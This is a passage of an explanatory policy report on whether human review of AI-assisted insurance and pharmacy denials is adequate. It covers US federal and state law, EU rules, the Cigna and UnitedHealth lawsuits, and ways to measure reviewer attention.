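A separate regulation, 422.101(c), requires the plan to base its decision on Medicare's coverage criteria, whether the care is reasonable and necessary, and the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes (eCFR, *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, the government's online text as of July 2026). The plan's medical director must take part where appropriate. A plan may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and it must publish them with the supporting evidence.

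*Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to the plans from CMS, the Medicare agency, explains how this applies to software. If a program predicts that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing facility, the plan may use the prediction to prepare for discharge, but it can't stop paying on day 17 because of the prediction. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care. A plan also can't refuse a hospital admission based on an algorithm's output alone.

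In the memo, CMS also says that plans cannot use AI to shift coverage criteria over time, because published criteria don't change from day to day. A model that gradually became stricter about who qualifies for rehabilitation would in effect apply unpublished criteria.

In 2024, the Biden administration proposed additional AI safeguards for Medicare Advantage plans. CMS (2025) announced on April 4, 2025, that it would not finalize them, in the fact sheet *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program*. According to Patil and Graham in *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*, the proposal would have prohibited plans from discriminating against patients when using AI in prior authorization. It mainly concerned equal access, so dropping it left the duties of professional review and individual assessment in place.

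Later rules don't appear to have changed this. Mondaq's *Ready For 2027?* reports that the final rule for 2027, issued in April 2026, unexpectedly revived some provisions left out a year earlier. But a month after the rule was issued, KFF still described the AI proposals as not finalized. In November 2026, the agency proposed its rules for 2028. A law firm's summary, McDermott Will & Schulte's *A Tale Of Two Quality Programs* (2026), mentions AI only in a test of risk adjustment, which pays plans more for sicker members.

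### What state laws require of the reviewer

State laws impose this duty in several ways, and some combine more than one. The table shows the main requirement for a medical-necessity denial in seven states.

| State | Main requirement | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California | AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care; a competent licensed professional makes the determination | January 1, 2025 |
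| Texas | An automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | September 1, 2025 |
| Washington | Only a licensed professional may deny, and AI may not be the "sole means" | June 11, 2026 |
| Arizona | The medical director must "individually review the denial" and use "independent medical judgment" | July 1, 2026 |
| Colorado | No denial "solely on the output" of AI without a professional's review and approval | January 1, 2027 |
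| Georgia | A licensed provider must review and approve a denial issued with AI | January 1, 2027 |
| Utah | A professional must use independent judgment that the AI's recommendation does not dictate | January 1, 2027 |

Laws that only bar AI as the sole basis of a denial require the least of the reviewer. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) lets a licensed clinician, physician or other regulated professional approve the denial if that person is competent to evaluate the clinical issues. Someone must also check the plan's terms of coverage. Georgia's Senate Bill 544 expressly allows AI to take part in decision-making, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). Under such laws, software can supply all the reasoning for a denial as long as a professional reviews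 and approves it.

California and Washington require a professional to make the decision to deny coverage, and they also regulate how that person reaches it. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) requires whoever denies a request to consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. California's Senate Bill 1120 has a very similar list.

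Washington's definition of AI covers systems trained on data, which would exclude the fixed rules that many insurers use. A separate sentence covers those rules by prohibiting "algorithms" from denying care on medical necessity without human review. Arizona's law avoids this problem by not mentioning technology. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Denial of prior authorization; review of prior authorization*, the medical director "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source," which includes a computer, a nurse or an outside contractor.

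Other requirements help regulators monitor how insurers use AI. Utah insurers must disclose to the state, doctors and patients whether they use AI to review prior authorization requests. Colorado insurers must keep audit logs and tell the state at which points they use AI and whether a person must approve a denial. Since June 2026, Maryland insurers have had to report their denials every quarter and indicate whether software was involved, Silverboard and colleagues write. According to KFF, the Texas insurance commissioner can inspect an automated system at any time. In a model bulletin, the NAIC tells insurers to document and test their AI systems, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026.

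Disclosure and audit duties don't require a person to take part in any particular decision, but a regulator would find it hard to enforce the other duties without them.

### One denial under each wording

Suppose the software finds no metformin claim and recommends denying Joan Pruitt's semaglutide. A nurse reads the generated summary and agrees. A physician then signs the denial without opening the chart.

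The denial would probably be lawful under the Colorado and Georgia laws because it doesn't rest solely on the software's output. A nurse considered the denial and a physician approved it. In Colorado, the nurse's approval might be enough on its own if she is competent to evaluate diabetes treatment. But Colorado's law doesn't define what counts as a review. If signing an unread file doesn't count, the insurer would have to rely on the nurse, who read only the summary.

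The insurer would have more trouble in Washington or California, where the person who denies care must consider the patient's history. It could argue that the summary conveyed the history, or that the nurse actually made the decision, since both states allow some licensed professionals other than physicians to decide. Washington's text doesn't settle whether reading a generated summary counts as "reviewing and considering" a clinical history, and California's wording raises the same question.

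The denial looks unlawful in Arizona because the medical director must review each denial individually, and here the physician relied entirely on the software and the nurse. If he had read the chart and agreed with them, the denial would probably comply, because the law allows him to reach the same conclusion. The law applies to a "service" that a provider has requested, so whether it protects Joan's prescription depends on how Arizona law defines that word.

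Utah's wording leads to much the same result but may be harder to enforce. A physician who signs whatever the software suggests isn't using independent judgment, but a physician who reviews the case carefully will often agree with the software too, so the state would need evidence of how the physician reached the decision.

Texas has the strictest wording, and the denial could be unlawful there even if the physician had read every page. If the software recommended the denial and the physician adopted it, the software arguably made the determination "partly." An insurer would answer that a recommendation isn't a determination until a person adopts it. *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, an article from the advocacy group National Health Law Program, describes the Texas law as prohibiting automated denials without human oversight. That looser reading would allow the physician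 to adopt the recommendation.

If Joan were in a Medicare Advantage plan and had asked for a medical service, either the nurse or the physician could satisfy the review rule, given enough expertise. But if neither had read her clinical notes or her doctor's recommendation, the plan would have more difficulty meeting its duty to base the decision on them.

None of these wordings guarantees that anyone would discover Joan's missing history. Colorado requires the AI system to consider her circumstances "as presented by the requesting provider," and her new doctor's request didn't mention metformin. Washington comes closest, because an insurer that lacks the information to decide an electronic request must ask for it within one calendar day. But this would help Joan only if the insurer treated the absent metformin claim as missing information rather than a failed criterion.

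Several of these laws take effect only in 2027, so courts have had little chance to settle such questions. An insurer can't tell from the statutes alone what a reviewer must do for a review to be adequate, which is partly a practical question.

### Denials that fall outside the rules

The largest gap is in self-funded employer plans, where the employer pays the claims itself and usually hires an insurer to administer them. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employer benefits, generally exempts these plans from state insurance laws. KFF expects it to block state AI rules on claims review as well. Two patients with cards from the same insurer could therefore have different rights to a human decision, even if the same software rejected the same treatment for both.

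ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor hasn't explained what this means when a plan uses AI. The department's claims regulation requires the plan to consult a health professional on an appeal that involves medical judgment, but not before the first denial. Employers also have a legal duty to act in patients' interest and monitor their vendors, but according to KFF, patients have not yet succeeded in suing employers over how they carry out this duty in health plans.

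A denial for missing paperwork can also bypass clinician review, because most human-review rules apply only to medical necessity. CMS allows Medicare Advantage plans to deny coverage when someone fails to follow prior authorization requirements. If the form lacks a laboratory result, software might reject the request without a doctor seeing it. In practice, paperwork and medical necessity are hard to separate. An insurer could describe Joan's problem as "metformin trial not documented," which sounds administrative, or "semaglutide not medically necessary," which sounds clinical. By choosing the first description, the insurer may avoid the duty of human review.

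Insurers can also pay for a cheaper service than the one billed, a practice called downcoding. For example, an insurer's software might reduce a doctor's bill for a long, complex visit to one for a routine visit. The patient has already received the care, so laws on prior authorization don't apply. Silverboard and colleagues single out Indiana's House Bill 1271, in force since July 2026, which prohibits insurers from downcoding a claim solely on the basis of AI, without a health professional's review of the medical record. Doctors likewise must not submit AI-prepared claims that neither they nor a billing professional has reviewed.

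Delay can have the same effect as a formal denial. If software asks for the same records twice, the patient may wait for weeks while the request stays open. California and Washington prohibit AI from delaying or denying care, although it will often be hard to prove that software caused a delay. If a Medicare Advantage plan doesn't decide in time and the delay would harm the patient's health, that failure counts as a decision she can appeal, according to the regulation that FindLaw reproduces. But she has to know that she can appeal, and start the appeal herself.

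Automatic rejections at the pharmacy counter are the most common case in which no person is involved. The PBM's software rejected Joan's first claim before anybody had assessed whether she needed the drug. Colorado's law covers PBMs and Washington's covers prescription drugs, but their human-review duties apply to an insurer's decision on medical necessity, and this kind of rejection happens before that decision. If Joan's doctor had never sent a request, nobody would have had a legal duty to review her case.

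### Deadlines, reasons and the insurers' pledge

Since January 2026, a federal rule that CMS issued in 2024 has required Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans to answer urgent prior authorization requests within 72 hours and standard requests within seven calendar days. Plans must also give a specific reason for a denial. Patil and Graham describe the wider set of changes, including the denial figures that plans must publish.

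These deadlines apply to medical services but not to drugs. In April 2026, CMS proposed extending the rule to prescriptions. TechTarget's *Payers face faster prior authorization approvals under CMS proposal* reports that plans would have 24 hours to decide urgent drug requests and 72 hours for standard ones, and would have to give specific reasons for denials. The changes would begin on October 1, 2027, if the agency finalizes them. The proposal covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans on the federal insurance marketplace, so it would not help most people with employer coverage.

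For someone like Joan, the specific reason could matter more than the deadline. A letter that says "not medically necessary" tells her little about what to fix. If it said "we have no record that you tried metformin," she could spot the mistake and ask the old clinic for its notes. But neither the deadlines nor the requirement to give a reason means a person has to examine the request. Short deadlines may even encourage insurers to automate more of the work.

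Insurers have also voluntarily promised some human review. In June 2025, UnitedHealthcare, Humana, Cigna, CVS Health and other large companies signed a pledge organized by AHIP, their trade association. KFF reports that many insurers pledged to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues. This could help patients in self-funded plans, since ERISA doesn't stop an insurer from reviewing those denials too. But a patient can't enforce the pledge the way a state can enforce a law, and it doesn't cover administrative denials.

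The results published so far concern a different part of the pledge. According to TechTarget, AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association reported in 2026 that participating insurers had cut prior authorizations by 11%, or 6.5 million requests, which implies that about 53 million remained. The cut could prevent wrong denials if insurers dropped requirements that patients had trouble meeting, but if they mostly dropped requests they nearly always approved, it would save patients time and prevent few denials. The figures also don't show how often a medical professional now examines a denial.

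### Can the federal government block state AI laws?

Congress could pass a law that overrides the state protections, which is known as pre-emption. The Trump administration wants such a law for many state AI rules. KFF reports that an attempt in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years failed in 2025. It also describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal AI policy, followed by legislative recommendations in 2026.

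The administration argues that differing state requirements are cumbersome and weaken American competitiveness. This argument has some basis in insurance, where a company selling coverage in Colorado, Utah and Texas must meet three different standards for the same denial and may need different records for each. KFF acknowledges that a single national standard could be simpler for the public to understand and easier to build consensus around.

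Opponents reply that there is no adequate federal standard to replace the state laws. The National Health Law Program argues that states have filled a gap left by Congress, and that federal pressure could push states toward weaker rules that insurers can easily evade. It also points out that an executive order can't pre-empt state laws. The Justice Department can sue, but a court would have to find a legal basis for striking down the state law.

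The opponents of pre-emption have the better argument on coverage denials, at least for now. The administration's recommendations contain nothing specific to claims review, so pre-empting state laws on those terms would remove the states' requirements without replacing them. A national rule requiring a competent professional to examine each medical-necessity denial could replace many of those laws and also protect people in self-funded plans.

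It's also unclear which insurance laws Congress would override. The administration's framework would leave states free to enforce general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud, and states have traditionally regulated insurance. Of the laws in the table, Arizona's may be the safest from being overridden because it regulates who may deny care and doesn't mention AI. A law like Colorado's, which sets record-keeping requirements specifically for AI systems, would be easier to present as AI regulation.

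As of May 2026, KFF still described pre-emption as an open question for Congress. Despite the executive order, Alabama, Indiana, Utah, Washington, Maryland, Georgia and Colorado enacted laws on insurers' use of AI between March and June 2026. State insurance laws therefore continue to apply unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

### The European position

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal to pay for treatment would often have such an effect. The right has exceptions, but because health data have special protection, a health insurer would usually need the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest to use one. The patient must also have suitable safeguards,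 such as the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

"Solely" raises the same problem as in Colorado, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted it broadly. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation that reviewers almost always accept might fall under Article 22 even though a person signs each denial. The case concerned credit, so it is still uncertain whether the ruling applies to health coverage.

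The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI uses it classifies as high-risk. These include assessing risk or setting prices for individual health insurance customers, and deciding whether people qualify for essential public services, including health care, when the AI is used by public authorities or companies acting for them. The Act doesn't clearly include a private insurer's decision to reject a particular claim, so Joan's denial might be high-risk in a public system but not under a private policy.

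These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for insurance and public-benefit uses, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR's limit on automated decisions already applies.

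## What makes a human override adequate?

A human override is adequate if the reviewer could realistically have decided differently, and if that decision would have reached the patient in time. A signature alone doesn't show that either was true. No single law contains a complete test, but European and American rules and two lawsuits against large insurers together support eight conditions.

### Eight conditions for a real review

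The best-known definition comes from the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions under the GDPR. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's result without any real influence over it, the decision still counts as fully automated.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output in a particular case. Article 26 adds that the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

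California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, define human involvement similarly. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

None of these standards fits Joan Pruitt's semaglutide denial exactly. The AI Act may not cover a private insurer, and California's privacy law exempts most of the patient information that insurers hold under federal health privacy rules. The standards are still useful because most American coverage laws require a review but don't define what it involves.

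| Condition | Main support | What it would require in Joan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | EU guidelines, California privacy rules | The physician can approve semaglutide without anyone's permission |
| Relevant expertise | AI Act, Medicare's review rule | She knows how doctors treat type 2 diabetes |
| The original record | EU guidelines, Medicare's coverage rule | She reads the clinical notes and can ask for missing ones |
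| Enough time | AI Act, indirectly | She can finish reading before she has to decide |
| A practical way to disagree | AI Act | Approving takes no more steps than denying |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Arizona Legislature, indirectly | Her pay doesn't depend on how often she agrees with the software |
| Recorded reasons | Colorado's audit logs, in part | The file shows what she read and why she agreed |
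| Effect before harm | Medicare's review rule | She decides before the denial letter goes out |

Time and freedom from penalties have the weakest legal support. None of these rules sets a minimum review time, and a reviewer could meet such a minimum by leaving a file open. Arizona's requirement of "independent medical judgment" is hard to reconcile with a bonus for following the software, but the law doesn't mention pay.

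A review can fail because of one missing condition, however well it meets the others. The share of errors that a reviewer catches, r in the escalation rule, is the product of three parts:

r = a × b × d

Here a is the share of wrong decisions in which the reviewer's file contains the fact that reveals the error, b is the chance that the reviewer notices it, and d is the chance that she then changes the decision in time. If these are 80%, 50% and 90%, the share of errors she corrects, r, is 36%. Giving her more time might raise b to 80%, and r would then rise to about 58%. In cases like Joan's, a is zero, so extra time wouldn't help unless the reviewer can also question the doctor before deciding.

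### Cigna's batch denials

The best-known allegation of inadequate review is in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action in federal court in California. The case concerns PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), software that compares the test or treatment on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's coverage policy doesn't list that diagnosis as a reason for the test or treatment, the software marks the claim for denial. Both sides' descriptions suggest that PxDx uses fixed rules rather than a predictive model.

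The patients allege in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening patients' files. They say the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Both figures come from a 2023 ProPublica investigation, and no court has found them true.

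If the figures are right, reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each took 100 hours in total, which one doctor could do in two and a half weeks. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or the work of about 75 full-time doctors over the two months.

An average can't show how long a doctor looked at any particular claim. A doctor who spends 20 minutes on a batch of 1,000 claims also averages 1.2 seconds per claim. If every claim in the batch paired the same test with the same diagnosis, 20 minutes would be enough to check that the policy excludes that combination, but not to find the patients whose doctors had entered an incomplete diagnosis or had an unusual reason for the test.

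Cigna denies the 1.2-second figure. It gives its own account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers for both sides signed. According to Cigna, PxDx speeds up approvals and sends claims that don't meet its coverage policies to medical directors, who review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim," and can then approve the denial. Cigna also says its medical directors can reverse a denial on appeal if they receive evidence that the service was necessary.

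On this account, the reviewers had the right expertise and could refuse to sign. The weakest point is the record they used. Cigna describes a review of billing information and doesn't mention the patient's chart. Such a review is inadequate for any claim whose outcome depends on something outside the bill, even if each doctor spent several minutes on it rather than the disputed 1.2 seconds. The chart might add nothing when the policy excludes a test for everyone with a given diagnosis.

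PxDx reviewed bills for care that patients had already received, so a wrong denial cost them money rather than delaying treatment. An appeal could undo that harm only for the patients who filed one. Arizona's law wouldn't apply to such denials because it covers only prior authorization.

The case also shows why the file should record how a reviewer reached a decision. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first named plaintiff, had an ultrasound in 2022 because her doctor suspected a risk of ovarian cancer. Cigna denied the claim as not medically necessary and she received a $198 bill, although the complaint quotes a Cigna policy that appears to cover the test in her situation. But according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted Cigna's argument that she and two other patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied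 their treatment, so she may never have had a PxDx denial.

Patients can't easily find out who or what reviewed their claims. Cigna says its letters give the specific reason for a denial, the policy behind it and instructions for appealing. The plaintiffs say the letters don't mention PxDx. Both could be true, because a letter can give the reason for a denial without disclosing how the claim was reviewed.

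In March 2025, the judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) quotes his finding that "all plaintiffs have failed to sufficiently allege facts" to support it. He let three patients continue with a claim that Cigna breached its duty under ERISA to act in plan members' interest. Two of them could also continue under California's unfair competition law, arguing that a state statute requires a licensed professional to decide medical necessity. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling doesn't confirm how Cigna's doctors worked.

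In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the parties report that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Only two patients were still named as plaintiffs. The parties asked that the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class be due October 29 and Cigna's reply in January 2027. The trial was already scheduled for November 30, 2027. The parties are sharing witnesses with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar case in Connecticut. Computer logs and doctors' testimony from these cases could establish how long the reviews took.

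### nH Predict and the Lokken case

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* raises a different problem, because the insurer says its doctors never rely on the software, nH Predict, when they deny care. Gene Lokken was in a UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that his medical records show a fractured leg and ankle in May 2022, that he received physical therapy in July, and that the plan didn't pay for his care after it denied coverage, but it denies that nH Predict was the reason.

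The tool belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020 to manage care after a hospital stay. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates how much function a patient in a skilled nursing facility is likely to regain, how much therapy she will need, how long she will stay, where similar patients went afterward, what help she will need at home and how likely she is to return to the hospital.

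About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, work with patients and facilities. A coordinator can approve further coverage but can't deny it, so doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians. The company says these physicians judge each patient individually under Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. It has also said the tool is only "a guide," according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

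This arrangement would satisfy several of the conditions, including expertise and authority. But the tool could still influence denials by affecting when coverage is reviewed. UnitedHealth Group says coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs the facility, although they make the final choice of date. If the tool predicts a 17-day stay, the coordinator may schedule a review for around day 17. The physician may then deny coverage without seeing the prediction that led to the review.

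The reported target matters more. According to InsuranceNewsNet's summary of a report by the health news outlet STAT, internal documents show that managers wanted clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. One percent of 17 days is about four hours. Since nobody can plan one patient's discharge that precisely, the target makes more sense as an average across many patients. A coordinator who let one patient stay three extra days would then need to cut three days from other patients' stays.

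If coordinators worked under such a target, the condition on penalties would not be met, even if the physicians were fully independent. Coordinators decide which cases the physicians see, and the target would discourage them from approving longer stays on their own. More referrals would also leave the physicians less time per case. As an illustration, if each coordinator referred three patients a day, each physician would have about 49 cases and less than ten minutes for each. No court has found that the target affected anyone's coverage.

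In February 2025, the trial judge dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract survived. UnitedHealthcare said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the judge limited the case to whether the insurer followed those documents. The case may therefore decide whether a company keeps a promise of human decisions if the people involved mostly follow a machine, but it won't directly decide whether the patients met Medicare's criteria for a longer stay.

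The March 9, 2026 *Order* of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota determines much of the evidence the patients can get from the company.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must provide | UnitedHealth need not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing-facility claims | Policies and training documents since January 2017 | The same for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where it doesn't use the tool |
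| nH Predict | How it works, who built it, and whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions | Data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Projected savings on care after a hospital stay | Companywide value and profits |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI in decisions on such care | Internal inquiries into other algorithms |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and physicians since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
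| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | |

The staff records probably matter most for judging the review. They could show whether coordinators had a target, whether managers enforced it and what happened to those who missed it, none of which could be learned from the source code. Without the data and rules, however, the patients' experts will find it harder to test how accurate the predictions were.

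The magistrate judge's order explains why this evidence is relevant but leaves the parties to argue later about whether the company used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. She also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but the insurer began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as the tool, so it is unclear from this figure which of them caused the rise.

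Later filings mostly concern money. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for human review and didn't get it. On this theory, members could claim damages without proving that any particular denial was wrong. On September 1, the court allowed UnitedHealth Group to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars lawsuits over a price that a company has filed with a regulator (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The company filed its new answer three days later.

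No court had certified a class by then. Elkins (2026), the magistrate judge who issued the March order, had set December 31, 2026 as the deadline for requesting certification and December 2027 as the earliest likely trial date in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. In September she gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps, so the later deadlines may also move.

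### A pharmacist who doubts an automated approval

Pharmacists are better able than most insurance reviewers to stop a decision, because they can usually decline to fill a prescription they believe is unsafe. For controlled drugs, federal regulations give the pharmacist a "corresponding responsibility," alongside the prescriber, to make sure the prescription has a legitimate medical purpose. But refusing a prescription doesn't correct it and can also cause harm.

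Suppose Utah's AI system renews the anticoagulant apixaban for an 82-year-old man. The pharmacist sees that a kidney specialist recently prescribed him two new drugs, and she wonders whether he now needs a lower dose. She can't change the dose herself. If she dispenses the renewal, he may bleed, and if she refuses it, he may run out and have a stroke. An emergency refill wouldn't solve the problem, because he would get the same dose.

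She therefore needs to reach a prescriber who can answer the same day. Doctronic's physician may never have seen the case, and the patient's own doctor has the kidney results but may not know about the renewal. The review is adequate only if, before the patient's tablets run out, the pharmacist can reach someone who has both the chart and the authority to change the prescription.

Staffing determines whether a pharmacist has time to attempt an override. If she checks 400 prescriptions in a ten-hour shift, she has 90 seconds for each, including time for patients' questions. A ten-minute call to a clinic takes as long as checking nearly seven prescriptions. If her employer grades her on how many prescriptions are ready on time, the call lowers her score even if she is right.

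Pharmacists have protested these conditions for years. In the fall of 2023, staff at CVS and then Walgreens stores walked out over understaffing. Since 2022, California has prohibited chain pharmacies from setting quotas for work such as filling prescriptions, which removes one penalty for slowing down. But the ban doesn't add staff, and a long line of patients creates pressure even without a quota.

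Automation could help if software took over routine checks and left the pharmacist more time for difficult ones. But an employer could instead cut staff, leaving her the same 90 seconds for harder cases. A pharmacy that relies on her judgment should schedule enough staff to allow time for calls, and should exclude prescriptions she has stopped for safety from its measures of speed.

### Why an override rate proves little

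The override rate is the share of the software's suggestions that reviewers replace with a different decision. Organizations can calculate it easily, but it combines the quality of the software with the quality of the review. Let e be the share of suggestions that are wrong, r the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right suggestions that she changes by mistake. Then

override rate = e × r + (1 − e) × f

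Two very different insurers can have the same rate. In this invented example, each insurer's software suggests 10,000 denials and, for simplicity, no reviewer changes a correct suggestion.

| | Accurate software, attentive reviewers | Poor software, passive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 20 | 1,000 |
| Share that reviewers correct | 90% | 1.8% |
| Overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong denials that remain | 2 | 982 |

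Both insurers would report an override rate of 0.18%. If Cigna's doctors almost never rejected a PxDx denial, Cigna could argue that the rules were accurate, the patients could argue that nobody was reading the denials, and the low override rate would be consistent with both arguments.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret, because the software may be poor or reviewers may distrust it and change good suggestions. An insurer should count changes from approval to denial separately from changes from denial to approval, since frequent changes in each direction indicate different problems.

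Planted test cases measure r directly. The insurer adds to the normal queue files that have a known correct answer and a wrong suggestion, without telling reviewers which files are tests. With 50 such cases, the attentive reviewers in the example would correct about 45, for an estimate of 90% (95% confidence interval roughly 78% to 97%). The passive reviewers would correct about one. Fifty cases would be enough to tell the two groups apart, but not to detect a small decline in attention.

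How well the test works depends on the planted errors. A pregnancy diagnosis under a man's name is much easier to notice than a note about metformin on page 60, so the insurer should copy real errors from past appeals. The test also needs files with correct suggestions, or a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The insurer should not send letters for test cases. In a pharmacy, planting a wrong pill is riskier, because a vial that passes the check could reach a patient. Photographs of vials are safer, but the pharmacist will probably know that she is taking a test.

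Blind second reviews also provide information about the software. A second qualified reviewer decides a random sample of real cases without seeing the software's suggestion or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose the first reviewers override 0.2% of suggested denials, while the blind reviewers approve 10% of the same requests. The gap could mean that the first reviewers are passive, but careful doctors also disagree sometimes. To measure how often, a third reviewer can decide some of the same cases blind. If the blind reviewers disagree in 3% of cases, ordinary differences of opinion probably explain only a small part of the gap.

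Neither method reveals facts that are missing from the file, as in Joan's case. For a small part of the sample, someone should therefore call the doctor's office and ask whether anything is missing.

### Does careful review cancel the savings?

An insurer can object that careful review of every case would remove the reason for buying the software, and this objection has some merit for small bills. At an illustrative physician cost of $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50. Under the escalation rule, reviewing the denial of a $198 ultrasound is worthwhile only if more than about 6% of such denials are wrong, even if the physician catches every error. For a $40 blood test, the threshold is about 31%.

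These thresholds account only for the bill, not for the harm to a patient who skips her next scan because she had to pay for the last one. They also don't justify denying small claims without review. An insurer that finds individual review too expensive could pay the claim or ask the doctor's office for the missing diagnosis code. Where the law requires a professional to decide, as the plaintiffs say it does in California, the insurer can't avoid that duty by showing that the review costs more than the claim.

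For larger decisions, reviewers can spend more time on some cases than on others. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests, and its software correctly approves 93,000 and proposes denying the rest, which would roughly match the approval rate in Medicare Advantage. Reviewing every request for five minutes would take about 8,300 hours. Reviewing only the 7,000 proposed denials, for 15 minutes each, would take 1,750 hours, and a five-minute check of 1% of the approvals would add about 80. The insurer would spend less than a quarter of the time overall, but three times as long on each proposed denial.

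This calculation assumes that software can identify nearly all the requests that deserve approval. In the Surescripts pilot, software automatically approved only about a third of requests. At that rate, 67,000 requests would remain, and reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 16,750 hours, twice as long as the short review of every request. Most of the remaining requests would probably need only a quick approval or one missing document, so staff could settle those first and leave the proposed denials for the physicians. But the savings would still be smaller than the 93% figure suggests.

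Pharmacies need a different priority because a wrong approval can injure the patient directly. They could concentrate on drugs for which a small mistake is dangerous, such as anticoagulants, insulin and opioids, and on any prescription whose dose has recently changed. They would still need to check a sample of the remaining prescriptions, since nobody can predict every kind of error.

Sending physicians only the proposed denials also encourages anchoring, because they know what the software recommended before they open a file. An insurer can reduce this effect by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved and hiding its recommendation until the physician has recorded a first decision.

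## Do AI-written summaries distort the review or the explanation of a denial?

AI-written summaries can distort both the review and the explanation of a denial, but the evidence on their errors is much better than the evidence on how those errors affect decisions. Before a decision, an insurer's reviewer may read a summary of the patient's file instead of the file itself, and a mistake in that summary can cause a wrong denial. After a denial, the patient, clinic or pharmacy may read a summary of the insurer's reasons, and a mistake there can prevent anyone from correcting a wrong denial.

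### How a true summary can lead to a wrong denial

In the original version of Joan Pruitt's case, the insurer never received the note about metformin. Suppose instead that her new doctor attached the old clinic's records to the semaglutide request, making a 60-page file. On page 47, her previous doctor wrote that Joan took metformin for six weeks and stopped because of constant diarrhea. The plan covers semaglutide for people who have tried metformin, so the request meets its criteria.

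The insurer's language model gives the reviewer this summary:

> Joan Pruitt, 59, has type 2 diabetes and takes glipizide. Her doctor requests weekly semaglutide and notes that she wants to lose weight. Her blood sugar remains above target. The plan has no record of a metformin claim.

Every sentence in the summary is true, but a reviewer who reads nothing else would probably deny the request. The same reviewer would probably approve it if the summary also said, "She stopped metformin three years ago because of constant diarrhea (page 47)." The insurer now has the note, but a reviewer who relies on this summary still won't see that fact.

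A second reviewer may not catch what an AI-written summary leaves out. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated healthcare paperwork, includes a typical insurer's review process. A nurse can approve a request, ask for more information or escalate the case to a physician, who can call the patient's doctor. If the nurse and the physician rely on the same summary, both will miss the same information.

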